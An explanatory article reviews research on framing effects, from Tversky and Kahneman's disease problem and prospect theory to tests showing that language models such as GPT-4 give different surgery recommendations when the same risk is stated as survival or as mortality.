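# Framing sensitivity of language models giving clinical and financial risk advice

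## What is a framing effect, and how could it enter a model's advice?

A framing effect is a change in a choice or in advice that comes from describing the same facts in different words. If 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation, a surgeon can say that the survival rate is 90% or that the mortality rate is 10%. A financial adviser can say that a $10,000 investment has an 80% chance of being worth at least $10,000 in five years, or that it has a 20% chance of being worth less. The two descriptions in each pair are equivalent, but people tend to view the operation or investment more favourably when they hear the positive one.

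A gain frame is a description that states the favourable outcome (survival, money kept, the chance of success), while a loss frame states the unfavourable one. Experiments usually give each wording to a different group of people and compare their answers. The framing gap is the share choosing or recommending an option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

Many people now ask questions of this kind to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots this way in the past year, the same share as use social media for health. Most wanted a quick answer, but some, especially younger adults, turned to chatbots partly because they had trouble affording or getting care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use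 AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. People's reasons included diagnosing themselves and learning more about lab results or treatments, and nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from the research organisation NORC, found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. There are fewer comparable figures for financial questions.

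A model is framing-sensitive if it recommends an operation to a patient who types "90% survive" but hedges about the same operation with a patient who types "10% die". Psychologists studied this behaviour in people for four decades before anyone tested a chatbot for it, and most tests of models use designs from that research.

### The disease problem

The best-known design comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first program.

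Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under the sure program, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the sure program and 78% chose the gamble. Both programs were equivalent to those in the first version, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The framing gap for the sure program was therefore 50 points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and a 1982 experiment tested framing in choices about lung cancer treatment.

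Neither answer is wrong on its own, because all the programs save 200 people on average and a preference for certainty is "a taste, not an error" (Gaines, 2025, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*). It is puzzling that this preference depends on the verb used to describe the programs, though researchers still dispute whether that makes it irrational.

The result has replicated well, though the effect is smaller than first reported. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and the disease problem was among those that replicated. By Gaines's account, their estimate was between 53% and 67% of the original effect. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, puts the effect at about 0.60 standard deviations. One of the studies behind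 that figure had more than 100,000 participants in 49 countries. In the survey comparison *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the problem before, and prior exposure made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) is the newest large replication. Its participants, 1,697 US adults, were spread across many variants of the wording. Each person answered four scenarios, including one about a disease and one about a $15,000 investment.

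| Source | Who answered | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 307 students | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Kühberger | Pooled results of more than 40 studies | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| *Online panels in social science research* | Mechanical Turk workers | 73.7% | 41.0% | 33 |
| DeKay | 118 US adults who saw the standard wording | 76.2% | 52.5% | 24 |

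In DeKay's sample, a slim majority still chose the sure option under loss wording. The frame changed many choices without reversing the majority preference. The same can happen with a model, so counting only reversals would miss part of the effect.

DeKay also tested the long-standing suspicion that the effect arises because the standard wording leaves out information. For example, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. When both options stated the good and bad outcomes in full, people chose the gamble 25.0% of the time under gain wording and 34.9% under loss wording, a gap of about 10 points among 477 people. Earlier studies of fully described options had typically found no gap, but they were small. So incomplete descriptions account for a good part of the classic effect, but apparently not all of it.

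Some replications have failed. Gaines recast the problem as a decision about loosening COVID-19 restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The gap was about 5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, most of the other pandemic-era replications that Gaines collected found effects at least as large as that of Klein and colleagues. In Gaines's own data, respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap (about 20 points, in a small subgroup) than those who did not. If the overall gap was small because a real pandemic made people think harder, we would expect the opposite of both results.

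### Prospect theory, worked through

Framing effects are inconsistent with standard decision theory. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Both wordings describe the same outcomes, so the person's preference should be the same under both.

In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they replace probabilities with "decision weights" that exaggerate small chances and shrink moderate and large ones. Wording can change the reference point. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

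From that starting point, sensitivity fades with distance. The step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave this a formula, with v standing for the subjective value of an outcome x:

- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

An exponent below 1 produces the fading sensitivity. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both numbers are medians from 25 people choosing among cash gambles, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

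Here is the disease problem with those numbers, using the plain probabilities and leaving decision weights aside:

- Gain frame, sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- Gain frame, gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 1/3 × 278 ≈ 93
- Loss frame, sure option: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- Loss frame, gamble: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ 2/3 × −627 ≈ −418

The option with the higher number is preferred. That is the sure option in the gain frame (106 against 93) and the gamble in the loss frame (−418 against −439). The preference reverses even though the facts are the same in both frames.

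The preference flips in this calculation because the value curve bends. With an exponent of exactly 1, the two options tie in both frames. People often explain framing by saying that losses hurt more than gains please, but that doesn't cause the flip here, because the 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss frame and any other positive number would leave their order unchanged. Restoring the 1992 decision weights strengthens the flip, since it hardly changes the value of the gain-frame gamble (about 94) and makes the loss-frame gamble considerably better (about −353).

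The theory predicts what most people choose better than what individuals choose. Read literally, it says everyone will take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, and Kühberger objects that it doesn't explain the quarter or so who do otherwise. It also doesn't specify how people interpret an incomplete description, though DeKay's results suggest that this interpretation accounts for much of the framing effect. Rival theories put more weight on the wording. In fuzzy-trace theory, for example, people reduce the gain frame to a choice between "some people are saved" and "some are saved or none are", and prefer the first because it sounds better. They reduce the loss frame to "some die" or "some die or none do", and prefer the second. This kind of explanation applies to a language model more easily than one based on the pain of losing, since a model processes words but has no savings to lose.

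### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

The operation example at the start of this section and the disease problem are different kinds of framing test. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that studies of framing in people looked contradictory because researchers had used the word "framing" for three different manipulations.

Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, presents a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, with both worded as gains or both as losses. Attribute framing changes the description of one property of a single option, such as an operation's survival rate or the fat content of minced beef. Prospect theory explains little about the beef example because it involves no gamble. The usual explanation is that "lean" and "survival" have pleasant associations, which make the option seem more appealing. Goal framing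 is used to persuade, as when a clinic stresses either what a patient gains by attending a screening or what the patient stands to lose by staying away.

The evidence for the three kinds of framing effect is uneven. Kühberger finds it strong for risky choices, positive but more limited for attributes, and weak for goals, where effects on persuasion are about a tenth of a standard deviation. The one meta-analysis of attribute framing that Kühberger knew of covered 25 studies of food. Favourable wording improved people's attitudes a lot (0.82 standard deviations) but barely changed their intentions (0.05). This is a reason to check whether an experiment asked a model to rate a treatment or to recommend one.

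Mixing up the types of framing can also lead to mistakes about the direction of the effect. Describing a single operation by its mortality rate makes it less appealing, but when a choice between a certain loss and a gamble is worded in terms of losses, the gamble becomes more appealing. If one researcher finds that loss wording makes a model cautious and another finds that it makes the same model reckless, both may be right, provided the first tested attributes and the second tested risky choices.

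### How a model arrives at its advice

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to complete "After lunch, I will need to get back to", and it suggested "work". When they first told it that the day was Saturday, it suggested "my weekend plans".

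Language models are useful because they respond to context, but this also means that framing can affect their advice. "A 10% chance of death" and "a 90% chance of survival" describe the same risk but are different inputs. A model may well treat them as equivalent, and may even write out the conversion before it answers, but nothing in how it generates an answer guarantees that it will.

Because the software picks among probable continuations, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely piece of text, and at a higher one it picks less likely pieces more often. A single pair of answers, one from each frame, is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect. If a model recommends an operation in 60% of runs whatever the wording, the two answers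 will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) with no framing effect. Researchers need many runs per wording, and a measure of same-frame disagreement, which is how often the model's answers differ when the prompt is identical.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran each version of each scenario 30 times per model under each condition, at a temperature of 1.0. They started a new conversation for every run so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and they shuffled the order of the options.

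Models also differ in how much they work through a problem before answering. A reasoning model is trained to do this at length, while a conversational model answers directly. Some products can do either. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the thinking step in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it would answer as directly as the other models in their study. A result for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" would be ambiguous without saying whether thinking was on.

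The first tests on models date from 2023, when Binz and Schulz found a framing effect in OpenAI's GPT-3 on classic vignettes, and Suri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged an item more effective when the prompt presented its features positively. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), Talboy and Fuller gave the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Each model chose a different program when the frame changed, although Bard answered consistently when they retested it that August.

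Later models show the effect too. Chandramouli and Gernand tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick in November 2026. When given only the scenario, all six showed large gaps, from 27 to 79 points. None of the six is a current flagship.

### Where the frame comes from

The obvious way for a framing effect to enter a model's advice is through the user's wording. A patient who has just read a list of complications might type the risk as a chance of harm, while a patient with a reassuring surgeon might type the same risk as a chance of avoiding harm, and probably neither thinks of the wording as a choice.

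A frame can also come from text the user didn't write. Many assistants search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt before the model answers. A fund's marketing page and a regulator's warning may describe the same product's record in opposite terms, so the advice could depend on which one the search returned. Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment included a similar setup on a small scale. In some conditions, the models could open information cards before choosing, and the "Benefits" card described outcomes as kept or saved while the "Worst case" card described the same outcomes as lost.

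A frame can also come from the operator, the business that builds a service on a model and gives the model standing instructions that users often cannot see. A clinic might tell its assistant to be encouraging about recovery, while a broker's compliance team might tell its assistant to put possible losses first. Either instruction frames every conversation on the service, even when the user asks a neutral question.

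Training is the hardest route to inspect. Suri and colleagues suggest that people who write about mortality rates tend to go on to write about avoiding things, and that a model that learns this pattern from enough human text could reproduce the avoidance without having any aversion. Developers then adjust the model, often using human ratings of its answers, and this can shift its behaviour on whole topics. Suri and colleagues had meant to reuse classic experiments about money, but ChatGPT so rarely gave a definite answer to financial questions, even hypothetical ones, that they had to write new scenarios on other subjects.

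Training also makes the tests harder to interpret. Suri once posted on social media that ChatGPT had answered a famous probability puzzle incorrectly, and the next day it answered correctly. The team guessed that human feedback had corrected it. The disease problem is at least as famous, and models' training text very likely includes it, along with decades of commentary on the "right" response. A model that answers it consistently may have learned to ignore framing in general or only how to answer this problem. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote their own scenarios but still could not rule out that a model had been trained on similar ones.

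## When is it a mistake for advice to change with the wording?

It is a mistake for advice to change with the wording when nothing that matters to the decision has changed. Under the principle that decision theorists call invariance, equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman wrote that theorists had openly rejected some other assumptions of expected utility theory, but accepted invariance so widely that most built it into their models without stating it.

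In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) gave a form that is easier to apply. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should make the same choice when they see either one alone.

Letting gains and losses steer separate decisions can cost money. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Overall, 73% combined the sure gain with the gamble on the loss, while only 3% chose the opposite pair. Adding up each pair gives:

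- the popular pair: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
- the unpopular pair: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

The unpopular pair is $10 better whether the gamble succeeds or fails. When 86 other people saw the totals for each pair, all of them chose it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, concede that choosing the worse pair is an error, though they doubt that such finely balanced pairs are common in real life. A financial adviser should still worry about this error, since clients make several decisions at once and may describe some as gains and others as losses.

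### Why the principle applies to advisers

Advice should depend on the facts and on what the client wants, so an adviser can't defend an odd recommendation as a matter of taste, the way a person choosing for themselves can defend an odd preference. If two patients have the same condition and the same priorities but word the odds differently, there is no good reason for a model to recommend surgery to only one of them.

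Advisers also have less excuse than patients for being swayed by the wording. A frightened patient may be unable to think about a 90% chance of survival once someone has mentioned the 10% chance of death, but the adviser isn't having the operation and can work out either figure by subtracting the other from 100%.

Sensitivity to wording is also a problem because whoever picks the wording can influence the advice, and that may be a fund's marketing department rather than the client. A misleading brochure could do much more damage if a widely used model retrieves it whenever someone asks about the fund than if it misleads only one investor.

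None of this helps if the two descriptions weren't really equivalent, and several researchers argue that in many framing experiments they weren't.

### Information leakage

A survival rate of 85% and a mortality rate of 15% are logically equivalent, because each implies the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that responding differently to two such descriptions is a mistake only if they are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Speakers rarely choose their wording at random, so everyday descriptions often fail this test.

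Their best-known example is a glass of water. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners recognize this. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. When the experimenter asked for the "half-empty" cup, they were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Similarly, people were more likely to infer that an old medical treatment had a lower survival rate than a new one if they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate.

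McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and others that connects these inferences to framing effects. Participants valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed a typical player's success rate, and those who read "made" tended to guess lower. The experimenters then gave a third group the player's full record of made and missed shots, with one of those guesses as background. The same difference in value appeared, although nobody in this group had seen a one-sided description. In a follow-up, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. Their basketball knowledge didn't reduce the effect when the question was about a medical treatment.

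This is a good defence of attribute framing in people. It works less well for the disease problem, where both programs have the same frame. Even if people infer something from the word "saved", it is unclear why that would lead them to favour the sure program over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established this.

The hint carried by the wording is also a weaker defence of a model's advice. A model answering a question about surgery should be in the position of the basketball expert. If the survival rate of the alternative treatment matters, the model can look it up or ask, which is more reliable than guessing from whether the user wrote "survive" or "die". The hint may also come from someone with an interest in the answer, such as the author of a brochure.

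People can recognise a hint in the wording and still reject it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report stating either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. The first version implies that boys set the standard. Among readers who didn't mention these sentences as an influence, 77% said boys were naturally better after reading the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

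### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, restated a different objection, first published in 2014. The arithmetic that makes the two versions of the disease problem equivalent assumes that "200" means exactly 200. But a reader might reasonably take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Of 600 people, saving at least 200 is better than letting at least 400 die, so this reader can choose the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other without contradiction.

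Mandel asked participants how they had read the number in a similar problem, and 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Only those who read it as "at least" showed a framing effect. When the description accounted for all 600 people, the share choosing "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

Later results supported this explanation less. In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" reduced the framing gap from 32 points to 16, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated that experiment in *Exactly* with about 98 people per condition instead of 38, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. A colleague who used the same word in a yearly class exercise had found the effect every time. Over two years combined, 63% of students chose the sure option when it was described as saving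 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die, a gap of 38 points.

In DeKay's large replication, fully described options still produced a gap of about 10 points. The replication also included pairs of gain and loss versions that left out the same information. Under the "at least" reading, none of the nine matched pairs should show a gap, but seven of them showed a significant one. McKenzie and colleagues add that the reading is implausible for gambles with money. Few people would take a sure loss of $750 to mean a loss of $750 or more.

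The ambiguity may explain part of the gap in the disease problem, but it is a weak excuse for framing effects in general. It hardly applies to a statement such as "of 100 patients, 90 survived the operation", since a reader can work out that the other ten died.

### When neither option is better

Invariance also assumes that one option is best for the person choosing. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this is often false, because people's values are too vague to rank every pair of options. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 and have no exact price at which they would stop being willing to buy it.

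One of their examples can easily be adapted to medicine. Suppose a patient scores treatments for survival and comfort, and values one point of survival at two to three points of comfort. A treatment that scores 5 on both beats one that scores 4 for survival and 6 for comfort, whatever weight in that range we give survival. But if the second treatment's comfort score rises to 7.5, the result depends on the weight. The second treatment wins by 15.5 to 15 at a weight of two, and loses by 19.5 to 20 at a weight of three. The patient's values don't determine which treatment is better, so neither choice is wrong. If the patient picks one treatment after hearing survival rates and the other after hearing mortality rates, we can't say which choice was the mistake.

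Many people apparently consider it a mistake when wording changes their own answers. Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them, but the evidence is mixed. In two experiments by Frisch, 69% and 47% of those who had answered the disease problem inconsistently agreed afterwards that both versions called for the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half thought this would be in the patient's interest, and hearing arguments on either side made no significant difference.

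I don't think this excuses an adviser, because an adviser can also say that the decision is close and depends on what the patient cares about. A model that confidently recommends surgery in one frame and confidently advises against it in the other leaves both patients unaware of this. The wording then determines a choice the patients could have made for themselves.

### Worried investors and published survival rates

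A client's wording is sometimes evidence about the client. An investor who asks about "a 20% chance of losing money" may be more anxious about losses than one who asks about "an 80% chance of at least breaking even", and that anxiety is relevant to investment advice. But a published survival rate describes other patients, and a user who copies it from a hospital's website has usually copied the hospital's wording too.

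A reasonable rule is that a client's wording may change a model's view of what the client wants, but not its estimate of the risk. The exception is when the writer knows something about the risk that the figure leaves out, as a surgeon describing their own patient might.

Even for the worried investor, wording alone is weak evidence. Suppose 30% of clients need unusually cautious advice, and that they use loss wording 60% of the time while everyone else uses it 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the problem:

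- after loss wording, the chance that a client needs cautious advice is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%
- after gain wording, it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42), or about 22%

Loss wording makes it more likely that a client needs the cautious advice, but most clients who use loss wording still don't need it, so a model that switched on this evidence alone would usually be wrong. It would do better to ask how the client would cope with a loss. If the client has already written "I need this money for rent in March", the advice should change whichever frame they used, because that is a fact about their situation.

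McKenzie and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist Funder between errors, which break a rule in a laboratory task, and mistakes, which have consequences in ordinary life. When experimenters assign the wording at random, it contains no information about the client, so a model that responds to it has made an error. The same habit might occasionally help real users, if those who write about losses want more caution, but the experiment can't show this without evidence about real users' preferences.

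### True equivalents and look-alikes

Before counting a changed answer as a mistake, a tester has to check that both wordings give the same facts, because some pairs look equivalent but aren't.

| One description | The other description | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of patients survive the operation | 10% of patients die in the operation | Yes, for the same patients and period |
| 80% chance of being worth at least $10,000 | 20% chance of being worth less than $10,000 | Yes, at the same date |
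| 80% chance of a profit | 20% chance of a loss | Only if breaking even is impossible |
| 90% of patients are alive after five years | 10% of patients die of the disease | No: some die later, or of other causes |
| The drug cuts the risk by 50% | The drug cuts the risk from 2% to 1% | Only if the reader knows the 2% baseline |
| 60% chance that it will lead to a positive outcome | 40% chance that it will not | Yes in logic, but readers may infer harm |

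The drug example causes the most trouble in medicine. A relative risk reduction is the drop in risk as a share of the original risk, while an absolute reduction is the drop in percentage points. Going from 2% to 1% is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of one percentage point, so 100 people must take the drug for one of them to benefit. The same 50% reduction helps ten people in every 100 if the risk starts at 20%, but only one in 10,000 if it starts at 0.02%.

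Suppose the drug also causes a serious side effect in one person in 200. If the baseline risk is 20%, the drug prevents 20 bad outcomes for each side effect it causes. If the baseline risk is 0.02%, it causes 50 side effects for each bad outcome it prevents. A model that strongly recommends the drug when given "a 50% reduction" but is cautious when given "from 2% to 1%" may therefore be responding to a real difference in the information in the prompt. Its mistake would be to make a recommendation based on "a 50% reduction" without asking for the baseline. Once both prompts include the baseline, the advice should be the same.

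The last row of the table is harder to judge. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the "will not lead to" wording in a benchmark of high-stakes advice. If a treatment helps 60% of patients, does nothing for 35% and harms 5%, it is true that 40% will not have a positive outcome, but a reader who takes this to mean that 40% will be harmed overestimates the danger eightfold. The gain wording doesn't explain what happens to the other 40% either, though it draws less attention to them. This misreading could cause some of the change in a model's advice. That is still a problem for the user, but a simple remedy is to state what the bad outcome is.

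Other studies described as framing research compare descriptions that aren't equivalent. Kühberger calls this "emphasis framing", which draws attention to different aspects of an issue, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. In one count of 380 framing papers, about 60% were of this kind and about 20% used equivalent descriptions. Presenting an annuity as "income for life" or as "giving up access to your savings" is also emphasis framing. Both descriptions can be true, but they mention different facts, so invariance doesn't require the same response.

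### Consistent advice can be wrong

A framing gap of zero doesn't show that a model's advice is right. A model that advises every patient against surgery has a gap of zero, as does one that answers "uncertain" to everything. Zhang and colleagues note that their own benchmark measures whether recommendations agree, and that most of its scenarios don't contain enough information to establish which recommendation is right.

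Kahneman and Tversky noted in their 1984 paper that judging every option by its average outcome guarantees invariance. A model following this rule would always recommend an 85% chance of $1,000 over a certain $800, because the gamble's average payout is $850. It would give the same advice to a millionaire and to someone who needs the $800 for rent, however the odds were worded. Most people prefer the sure $800, and Kahneman and Tversky considered the rule clearly inadequate for financial choices.

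Inconsistency is more informative if one answer is right. Suppose a model recommends an operation in 90% of runs under gain wording and 50% under loss wording. If the operation is the right choice, the model is wrong in 10% of the first set and 50% of the second, an average of 30%. If it is the wrong choice, the average is 70%. In general, the average error rate across the two frames is at least half the framing gap. Here the gap is 40 percentage points, so the minimum is 20%. A tester can calculate this minimum without any medical knowledge, but calculating the actual error rate requires someone who knows whether the patient should have the operation.

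## Do treatment recommendations change between survival and mortality figures?

GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the prompt gave survival figures, but in only 12% when the prompt gave mortality figures. A Google model in the same study showed no such effect. The scenario closely resembles one that researchers gave to patients and doctors in 1982, in the experiment usually cited for how people respond to the two framings.

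### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery killed some patients straight away but left more alive after five years than radiation did. Some participants read sentences giving the survival figures for each treatment, and others read sentences giving the mortality figures.

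| Of 100 patients | Surgery, survival wording | Radiation, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 live | all live | 10 die | none die |
| By the end of the first year | 68 alive | 77 alive | 32 die | 23 die |
| By the end of five years | 34 alive | 22 alive | 66 die | 78 die |

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), which uses the experiment as an example, reports that 18% chose radiation under survival wording and 44% under mortality wording. The share choosing surgery therefore fell from 82% to 56%, a framing gap of 26 points. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that the two groups had 217 and 336 people. They don't give separate percentages for patients and physicians, but they report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students who knew statistics, than among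 clinic patients.

The direction can look odd beside the disease problem, where loss wording made the gamble more popular. Here loss wording drove people away from the treatment with the immediate risk. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Prospect theory's value curve, which is steepest near zero, gives the same answer. With the exponent of 0.88 from their 1992 paper, and leaving out the multiplier for losses, which again makes no difference to the order, the two treatments compare like this:

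- Survival wording: radiation's advantage during treatment is 100^0.88 − 90^0.88 ≈ 5.1, and surgery's advantage at five years is 34^0.88 − 22^0.88 ≈ 7.1
- Mortality wording: radiation's advantage during treatment is 10^0.88 − 0 ≈ 7.6, and surgery's advantage at five years is 78^0.88 − 66^0.88 ≈ 6.3

Surgery's long-term benefit outweighs its initial danger in the survival frame but not in the mortality frame. This comparison is only an illustration, because it ignores the one-year figures, which favour radiation in both frames, and because the theory doesn't specify how much weight a patient should give to each date.

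### Did people add up the deaths?

Another possible explanation for the 1982 result is that people misread the numbers. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during surgery, 32 have died by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. The figures are cumulative, but a reader who takes them as separate groups will count 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients. Radiation will then look like the better treatment in the long run as well as the short run.

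Macchi and Zulato (2021) found in *Numbers do not add up!* that many people did this. They first gave the original wording to 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine and a third statistics. Under survival wording, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% under mortality wording, and the effect was statistically significant in all three groups: medical students, statistics students and the rest. One student calculated the totals of 108 and 101, said this was impossible, and still chose radiation.

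They then rewrote the mortality version so that the deaths did add up: 10 during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With this wording, the framing effect disappeared among 90 new students, with 73.3% choosing surgery in the survival frame and 71.1% in the mortality frame. Another 90 students who saw the original wording still showed a 42-point gap.

A third study, with 430 Italians, used only mortality figures. Under the original wording, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% when each figure counted only the additional deaths. More people also said the numbers were wrong under the original wording (about half, versus about one in nine with the clearer version). Of the 117 who chose radiation under the original wording, 45% said they did so for its long-term results, although radiation's long-term results are worse.

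Misreading probably doesn't explain every version of the effect. *Puzzle*, a short article on Statistics.com, describes an experiment in which physicians read a single figure, either a one-month survival rate of 90% or a 10% mortality rate in the first month. They didn't have to add anything up, yet 84% of those who read the survival figure chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read the mortality figure.

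| Who answered | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues, figures from *Constructive Decision Theory* | 82% | 56% | 26 |
| McNeil and colleagues, figures from Macchi and Zulato | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Physicians in *Puzzle* | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| Macchi and Zulato, first study, original wording | 81.3% | 20.0% | 61 |
| Macchi and Zulato, second study, original wording | 64.4% | 22.2% | 42 |
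| Macchi and Zulato, second study, additional deaths only | 73.3% | 71.1% | 2 |

The two sets of figures for 1982 probably count different people. The 553 participants behind the 26-point gap are fewer than half of the 1,153 who took part, and McNeil and colleagues also had groups who saw life expectancies or didn't know which treatment was which. The gap in people's answers ranges from almost nothing to 61 points, depending on who answers and how clear the question is, so there is no single human baseline to compare a model with.

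There is less evidence from real consultations, and it points against a framing effect. *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on additional therapy for breast cancer. Siminoff and Fetting expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when doctors described outcomes negatively, but found no significant association between framing and treatment. The study didn't randomize the wording, so it can't rule out an effect. Still, patients in a consultation can ask questions and hear the same risk put several ways, unlike participants who read a single paragraph.

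### GPT-4 and 500 imaginary clinicians

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro for ten biases known from research on doctors. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a short clinical case with the same clinical facts. They also wrote system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's question, telling the model to answer as a particular clinician. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that there were 500 of these personas, which differed in specialty, years of experience, gender and place of practice. The models answered both versions of all ten cases as each persona, in free text.

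In the lung cancer case, GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers under survival wording and 12% under mortality wording. This 63-point gap was significantly larger than the 34-point gap Petrova gives for human physicians, a figure that matches the experiment in *Puzzle*.

Two of the other biases were even larger, while a third was absent:

- **Primacy:** GPT-4 listed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) as a possible diagnosis every time the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease.
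- **Hindsight:** GPT-4 rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient later died, and in none if the patient recovered.
- **Base rates:** GPT-4 allowed correctly for false positives on a viral screening test in 94% of answers to one version and 93% to the other. Clinicians often get this wrong.

The framing result is more surprising given the base-rate result, because a model that can work out how a disease's prevalence changes the meaning of a positive test can certainly convert 10% mortality into 90% survival. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1986 that people would choose consistently in the lung cancer problem if they converted every figure into a survival rate, but that people don't do this spontaneously. GPT-4 apparently didn't either, or it did and the conversion didn't affect its recommendation.

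Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, but it had other biases. When a case put pressure on the clinician to order a test, Gemini became less likely to order it, the opposite of what people usually do. Petrova doesn't report how often Gemini recommended surgery. If it did so in half its answers under both wordings, the framing made no difference, but if it always recommended surgery, it could still be sensitive to framing without the results showing it.

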